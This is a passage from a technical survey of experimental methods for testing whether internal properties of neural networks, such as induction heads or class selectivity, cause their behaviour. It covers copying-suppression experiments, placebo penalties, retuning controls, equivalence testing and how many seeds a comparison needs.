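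This also affects the test that excludes the right answer from the examples. In the example about capitals, every answer follows a colon, so a Hapax model has learned not to repeat any earlier answer. On this test, that habit is always correct. It helps most on tasks with few possible answers. If a text can only be positive or negative, all five examples show the wrong label, and a model that avoids repeating them will do well. On that task, the larger Hapax model scored 86.7% and the ordinary one 20.6%. The Hapax model's overall lead on this test is probably due largely to its design.

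The standard test has the opposite bias, because models can score points by repeating labels. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. The ordinary model scored 23.9%, about what guessing would give, and 0.0% when the answer was excluded. The Hapax model scored 1.4% and 3.5%. Neither model seems able to do the task, so the fall from 23.9% to 1.4% is not the loss of an ability. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much of the sharp drop on classifying passages reflects lost ability.

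The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changed either model's scores. The ordinary model gave the correct past tense of a verb 55.3% of the time, and the Hapax model did so 78.2% of the time. Avoiding earlier answers may have helped, but it can't supply the correct past tense. These results show that some abstractive in-context learning can develop in a model that copies much less than usual and never goes through the sudden change, though not that suppressing copying makes a model better at it.

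### Copying that remains

The Hapax model also kept some ability to copy. Its accuracy on random sequences was 14% of the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps and 34% at the end, so the ability seems to have grown during training. It may come from near-identical tokens. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, so a model can still benefit from learning to match them.

A stricter version of Hapax drops tokens from the loss even when the earlier pair was merely similar. It dropped 52.5% of tokens and reduced copying by 89%, but average accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The researchers think it more likely that the stricter rule removed useful training signal than that abstractive learning needs the last of the copying. A few results support them. Although this model could hardly copy, it named capitals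 about as well as the ordinary model (29.1% against 29.6%) and translated better. Training a model with 52.5% of tokens dropped at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

The random control they ran ended at 5,000 steps, soon after abstractive ability begins to appear, so the final scores have no random control to compare against. The main comparison also uses a single seed. Two further seeds gave similar patterns, though on different hardware and with a different number format.

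The Hapax model is a much worse general language model than the ordinary one. After 5,000 steps, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the random control. The increase in loss appears to be concentrated on repeated text, since the Hapax model had a lower loss than the ordinary model at the positions the researchers examined where copying doesn't help.

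Ordinary models still seem to depend on the induction circuit. When Şahin and colleagues removed two previous-token heads from the ordinary model, its accuracy dropped almost to zero, while the Hapax model's accuracy declined gradually as they removed more heads.

### Penalties and incentives compared

The experiments differ in what they changed and in what happened to the score and the behaviour:

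| Intervention | Prefix-matching score | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on random sequences | Unchanged on natural text | Unchanged on natural text |
| Penalty on training text | Lower | Survives by another route |
| Resetting high-scoring heads | More high-scoring heads | No lasting suppression |
| Hapax | Much lower | Reduced by two thirds |

Penalising the score discourages one way of copying, but the task loss still rewards copying, so training favours any other way that the score misses. Under Hapax, no way of copying brings a benefit, which makes displacement less likely. However, Hapax also changes the task, because the model learns a slightly different language in which nobody repeats a phrase.

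In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) measured how much repetition a model needs before it learns to copy. They trained 60 small transformers on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared (frequency) and how often the same token then followed it (reliability). When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more, but not at 10% or 20%. The best prefix-matching score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. In these terms, Hapax sets reliability to zero among the predictions that count, however often tokens reappear.

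### Patterning

Şahin and colleagues chose which tokens to drop because they knew how induction heads work. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to calculate which data to change from measurements of the model itself. They describe the model's internal structure by a list of numbers, μ, and the weighting of the training data by another list, h. For small changes,

change in μ = χ × change in h

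where χ is a table of susceptibilities, which record how strongly each part of the structure responds to extra weight on each piece of data. If one unit of extra weight on some tokens raises a structural number by 0.5, then raising it by 0.2 takes 0.4 units. With many numbers and many tokens, the researcher inverts the whole table to find the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in structure.

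They tested this on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each token they estimated 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second strongest pattern separated tokens that complete a repeated phrase from other tokens. They multiplied the loss on the phrase-completing tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting.

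At a weight of 0, a setting that closely resembles Hapax, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head, while models at a weight of 4 often had three. The score is more trustworthy here than in the penalty experiment because it was never part of the loss, so training did not reward getting around it. Loss on the original text was also highest at a weight of 0, as expected if the models had really lost the ability to copy.

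The intervention affected more than its target. At a weight of 0, it also changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and at weights of 2 and 4 it raised the loss on ordinary text. The experiment did not test whether in-context learning survives without induction heads, which Hapax was designed to test. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

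In their second experiment, they judged success by behaviour. They trained small transformers to say whether a string of brackets is properly nested. A model could fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by just checking that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. Only unfamiliar strings such as "))((" show which rule it has learned. After ordinary training, average accuracy on those strings was 31%. Adding training strings that were properly nested except for two surplus closing brackets lowered it to 0.4%, so all 100 models had learned to count. Adding a different set of strings raised it to 50%.

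That second set worked for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen the strings to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Instead, both solutions became simpler, and the nesting solution more so. If they had checked only the behaviour, they would have attributed the result to the wrong mechanism.

### More induction heads without more ability

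Raising a measure can also mislead. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. In the two smaller model sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual. But average scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simpler in-context tasks.

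The added heads also seem to have mattered less. Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads from each layer lowered the billion-parameter model's score on the simpler tasks by 19.5% after ordinary training and by 14.5% after training with the repeats. Sabry and Belz suggest that the repeats produced redundant heads that can replace one another. These figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%. The repeats also replaced natural text, which may partly explain why models trained on them predicted ordinary text less well.

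Adding a pattern works better when a task has only one solution and the researcher knows what it is. The attention bias that sped up learning in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also worked for predicting cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. An added pattern only has to help the model reach a solution in one way, while a penalty has to block every way of reaching one.

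### Checking for displacement

The most direct check is to test whether the model still performs the function. Şahin and colleagues discovered the shifted attention pattern only because they tested whether the penalized model could repeat random sequences. Random tokens work well here because a model can't predict them from its knowledge of language. The test should also use inputs unlike those used to compute the penalty, or it will miss a model that has learned to behave differently on the penalized inputs.

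A second check is to use measures that training did not optimize. For an induction head, one can measure whether its output makes the copied token more likely, which doesn't depend on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models similarly needed to be checked both before and after the normalization step. Measures can disagree even when none of them has been penalized. In some of Aoyama and colleagues' artificial languages, each token was independent of the one before, except where repetition was added. For these languages, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads, but other measures detected partial copying.

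Behavioural tests can also miss an ability that a model has but does not use, as the Hapax model shows. One way to look for a hidden ability is to train the model briefly on ordinary text, with every token counting towards the loss. If copying then returns in far fewer steps than a new model needs to learn it, much of the mechanism was probably already there.

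## Side effects and the controls that expose them

Even when a penalty changes a property without displacing it, the result can mislead, because the penalty may have side effects that violate the exclusion restriction. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) considered using penalties to find out what makes networks generalise, but decided against it. A penalty can make training so much harder that it fails to lower the measure, and then the experiment shows nothing. Ordinary training may also keep the measure low already, so that adding a penalty changes little and the measure wrongly appears not to matter.

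### How side effects bias the result

Each training step follows the sum of two gradients, one from the task loss and one from the penalty. Suppose the task gradient has length 1 and the penalty gradient, at a right angle to it, has length 3. Their sum has length 3.16. Many training setups cap the gradient's length, and a cap of 1 shrinks the task's part of the step from 1 to 0.32. For the task, this is like cutting the learning rate by about two thirds. Without a cap, the weights move about three times as far, which can make training unstable. Accuracy usually falls in both cases, though it could rise if the original learning rate was a poor choice.

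A penalty can also change the scale of the activations. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, so it halves when every activation in a layer halves. With ReLU units, the next layer can then double its weights and compute what it did before. The penalty has fallen without making any unit inactive, so sparsity can look irrelevant when it simply hasn't changed. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) gives a similar example, in which an upper bound on a simple classifier's error depends on the size of its weights, even though multiplying them all by a positive constant changes none of the classifier's answers.

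Some penalties leave the network with less capacity for the task. For example, encouraging selectivity in ResNet20 killed units. Other penalties raise accuracy by reducing overfitting, regardless of which property they target. Researchers may also tune the learning rate and weight decay for the ordinary network and reuse them for the penalised ones, which puts the penalised networks at a disadvantage.

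| Side effect | Usual change in accuracy | How the property looks if the penalty lowers it | How it looks if the penalty raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less of each update goes to the task | Down | Helpful | Harmful |
| Lost capacity | Down | Helpful | Harmful |
| Settings tuned only for the ordinary network | Down | Helpful | Harmful |
| Less overfitting | Up | Harmful | Helpful |
| Rescaled activations | Little | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

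These effects can cancel out, so unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that there were none.

### Placebo penalties

One placebo test comes from visual question answering, in which models answer questions about images. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people marked as important. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reversed the marks, so that the models learned to rely on the parts people considered unimportant. The results were within 0.3% of those with the correct marks, so most of the gain from these methods didn't seem to depend on relying on the right parts of the image.

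*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that the data were at fault. Many test questions concern things missing from the visual information the model receives, so no method could teach it to look at them. The training marks for relevant objects were also unreliable. In one dataset, a common method that chose objects by location marked 5.4 per question, while matching by meaning marked only 2.6. If the "relevant" marks include that many irrelevant objects, the real treatment is partly a placebo, and similar results from the two are less surprising. Researchers therefore need to check both that the treatment changed the property and that the placebo didn't.

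A placebo should also disturb training about as much as the real penalty does. For class selectivity, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train with the real penalty and record the length of its gradient in each layer at every step.
2. Choose another function of the same activations, such as the selectivity index computed with shuffled class labels.
3. Train with that function, rescaling its gradient to the recorded lengths. If the real gradient had length 0.6 and the placebo's has length 0.2, multiply the placebo's by 3.
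4. Check that selectivity stayed at its ordinary level.

The last step matters because a unit that responds equally to random groups of images may also respond more equally to real classes. The control would then include some of the intervention being tested.

A placebo penalty may not be as disruptive as the real one even if their gradients are equally long, because the real penalty's gradient may point against the task gradient while the placebo's is roughly perpendicular to it. But matching the direction too could remove the effect under study, because if a network needs selectivity, any penalty on selectivity will conflict with the task.

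### Retuning and matched task loss

To retune fairly, a researcher searches the same ranges of learning rate, weight decay and other settings for every condition, with the same number of trial runs. She picks each condition's best settings on validation data, then trains networks from new seeds and reports only those results. Retuning also tests whether the selectivity penalty helps only as a generic regulariser. If the ordinary network gains as much from stronger weight decay as it did from the penalty, the penalty's gain is no longer evidence about selectivity.

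Tuning one model more than the other can produce an apparent gain even when the property has no effect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 20 equally good settings will look about 0.56 points better than average. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that such gains barely carry over to other test images. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and split the test images in half. After 64 epochs, the quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

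Even after retuning, some networks may be further along in training than others. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01, instead of after a fixed number of epochs. In a penalty experiment, the researcher should match networks on the task loss alone, because the total loss includes the penalty. If the penalised network still does worse on new images, slower learning is probably not the reason.

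However, if the property helps a network fit its training data, matching removes that benefit from the comparison. Matching can also exclude the networks that the penalty damaged most, because they never reach the target. Jiang and colleagues discarded the networks that failed to reach their target, which were less than 5% of the total. If a penalty kept half the networks from reaching the target, comparing the rest would be misleading, so results after equal training are worth reporting too.

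### Several strengths and more than one method

A researcher who both raises and lowers a property can separate the part of the effect that reverses from the part that doesn't. Suppose raising selectivity lowers accuracy by 3 points, and lowering it raises accuracy by 1. This is consistent with a 2-point effect that reverses and a 1-point loss in both directions. As in Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, the shared loss could occur because the penalty disrupts training or because ordinary networks are already near the best level of selectivity. The calculation assumes that side effects are the same in both directions, which may not be true.

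Using several strengths helps when the property reaches a limit. If selectivity is already zero at a strength of 10 and accuracy keeps falling as the strength rises to 20, the later losses can't come from further loss of selectivity.

Two unrelated methods of changing the same property are more informative because they are less likely to share side effects. If one method lowers selectivity by 0.2 and thereby raises accuracy by 2 points, a second method that lowers selectivity by 0.1 should raise accuracy by about 1 point. If the second method lowers accuracy instead, at least one of the methods must affect accuracy other than through selectivity, or the two must change different aspects of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos ran into this problem when their index penalty improved ResNet18 and their d′ penalty didn't.

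Jiang and colleagues extended this idea to seven training settings, including depth, width and learning rate. They tried three values of each, which gave 2,187 networks, and tested whether more than 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). They compared networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over the settings, to reduce misleading correlations in which a setting changes the measure and the gap separately. A measure that recorded only depth would have a rank correlation of 0.362 with the gap across all networks, but only 0.11 after this averaging.

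They also calculated how much a measure reveals about the gap when the researcher already knows one or two settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure based on the largest singular values of the weights scored only 0.08 when they held depth fixed, but at least 0.20 when they held any other setting fixed. Much of its apparent predictive power therefore came from depth.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a true cause shouldn't work in some settings and fail in others. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. Each measure predicted the wrong direction with every seed for at least one change of settings. Averaging carries the same risk in penalty experiments. An average over Leavitt and Morcos's networks would hide that lowering selectivity improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

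Later work still uses the test that holds settings fixed. The *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) on predicting generalisation used it to judge whether a measure is causally informative, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) used it again. But the test holds at most two settings fixed at once and doesn't hold other measures fixed, so something else that changes along with the measure could still be the real cause.

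### A four-arm experiment

The following hypothetical experiment combines most of these controls. The researcher retunes every arm with equal effort and stops training each one at the same task loss. She also lowers selectivity in a second way, by adding a normalisation step to the network.

| Arm | Selectivity | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 70.0% | – |
| Selectivity penalty | 0.20 | 72.0% | +2.0 |
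| Placebo penalty | 0.40 | 71.5% | +1.5 |
| Normalisation step | 0.20 | 70.5% | +0.5 |

The gains are unlikely to come from better settings alone, because she retuned the ordinary arm. The penalty arm shows that a network can reach 70% without a selectivity of 0.40. Lower selectivity can't explain the whole 2-point gain, because the similar disturbance in the placebo arm produces 1.5 points without lowering selectivity. The normalisation arm makes it less likely that the remaining half point comes from something specific to the penalty. If that arm had scored 70.0%, the half point would have looked like a side effect that the placebo didn't reproduce.

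The argument assumes that side effects and the effect of selectivity are additive. Normalisation also has side effects, so ideally it would have its own placebo. The half-point difference is small and could easily be due to chance.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the researcher trained five networks per arm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the penalty and the placebo then runs from about −0.2 to +1.2 points. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes effects of more than a point, so the experiment is inconclusive.

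Researchers often report non-significant results as "no effect". In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained those words, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that no ordinary statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. A test can, however, show that any difference is too small to matter.

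Equivalence testing checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin the researcher chooses before the experiment, such as half a point. She tests whether she can reject both a gain of at least half a point and a loss of at least half a point, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. A statistically significant result can still pass this test. For example, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 indicates an effect that is real but smaller than the margin.

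The margin has to depend on the purpose of the experiment. Tomek and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest difference that would still support the theory. If a theory predicts that a network without selective units will lose at least 2 points, a 2-point margin is small enough to test it. Someone deciding whether to use the penalty in practice might need a much smaller margin.

### How many seeds exclude a half-point change?

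Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of seeds needed in each arm:

n = 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds and m is the margin. The value 1.645 is for a 5% level in each test, and 1.282 is for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. With s and m both at 0.5 points, n is 17.1, so the researcher needs 18 seeds per arm. With five seeds per arm, the 90% interval would be about ±0.59 points, so she couldn't exclude a half-point change even if the two averages were identical.

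Eighteen seeds per arm is the best case. She needs about 50 if the true difference is a quarter of a point, because the result is then closer to the margin, and about 70 if the spread is 1 point instead of 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos's 20 seeds compare well with these numbers. For ResNet18 at α = −1, their 95% intervals were less than ±0.2 points, which implies a 90% interval of at most about ±0.24 points on the difference between two averages. They detected no change at α = −3. If their intervals there were similar, they could exclude a half-point effect as long as the averages differed by less than about a quarter of a point.

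The spread between seeds varies widely. Jordan measured a standard deviation of 0.15 points after 64 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, but 0.56 after four. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that the seed alone could easily explain a half-point difference on the same dataset. Knopov and Shvai used a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, so ruling out a half-point change would take nearly 130 seeds per arm. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *What Broke & Why* (2026), the spread was about 5 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 99 seeds per arm.

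Robustness can vary even more across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change alters the network's answer. That share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. By the formula above, ruling out a 10-point change would take more than 140 seeds per arm. A number of seeds that is ample for measuring clean accuracy may therefore be far too few for measuring robustness.

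Knopov and Shvai started from an earlier comparison that had failed to establish that the methods were equivalent, using two runs per method. Given the spread in those runs, the comparison had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical. It would have needed about 12 runs per method.

They also tested the common practice of estimating the spread from a small pilot. With five pilot runs per method, the formula should have given an 80% chance of success, but on the 1,000 networks it gave only 60–66%. Small pilots often underestimate the spread, partly because they miss the occasional very bad seed. Using the upper end of the plausible range for the spread raised the chance of success to about 78–80%, but required more runs.

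Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed, because the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two architectures on the same 30 seeds, bases its seed count on the variance of those differences. But pairing only helps if a seed has similar effects in both arms. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, the networks' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they didn't, so matching seeds probably didn't help.

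### What counts as one observation

Testing on thousands of images makes the estimate of each network's accuracy more precise, but it can't make up for having few seeds because it doesn't show how much another training run would differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reruns with new seeds as the control condition, because they show how much results vary when the method stays the same. In its experiments, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

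Jordan found that most of the spread between fully trained CIFAR-10 networks came from the particular test images used. The variance between those networks would be about a twentieth as large on an unlimited supply of similar images. A claim about one benchmark therefore needs enough seeds, and extending it to images in general also requires enough test images.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, used equivalence tests to argue that a structural property, the routing design, doesn't matter. They trained five designs from three seeds each and concluded that the designs were equivalent to within about 1 point of perplexity.

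They calculated their intervals by resampling batches of text, which leaves out the variation between seeds. Their conclusion still holds if the intervals are calculated from the 15 perplexities they list, with training runs as the unit, because the 90% interval for every pair of designs remains inside the margin. The margin is more doubtful. They included a standard router with more parameters to check that their test could detect a real difference, and it fell outside the equivalent group. But its loss was only 0.033 below that of the best of the five designs, and the margin was 0.03, so designs could count as "equivalent" while differing by almost as much as a difference they considered real.

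*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) makes both choices more carefully. It compares two kinds of probe, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. It averages over seeds, treats each of ten language models as one observation, and sets its margin at twice a tolerance estimated from the data.

### Controls in the main studies

Tests of several strengths are more common in the main studies than anything close to a placebo.

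| Study | Property | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Morcos | Class selectivity | Both directions; many strengths; second penalty (d′); 20 seeds for most networks |
| Ranadive and colleagues | Early class selectivity | Both directions; several strengths and starting times; five seeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Syntactic attention | Both directions; several stopping times; three seeds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Early sharp attention | Slower learning in the whole network; separate entropy penalty; three seeds |
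| Nai and colleagues | Disentanglement | Comparison at similar informativeness; several measures |
| Elhage and colleagues | Single-meaning neurons | Extra LayerNorm without SoLU; blinded raters |
| Wang and colleagues | Single-meaning neurons | Two substitutions close to a placebo |
| Yan and colleagues | Single-meaning neurons | Second penalty (L1) |
| Gao and colleagues | Weight sparsity | Comparison at matched pretraining loss |
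| Viviano and colleagues | Saliency maps | Shuffled images without a penalty; three penalties; ten seeds |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | Object-like gradients | Both directions; gradient-length penalty |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Edge-like gradients | Separate length and alignment penalties |
| Şahin and colleagues | Induction heads | Random masking of equally many tokens; several interventions |
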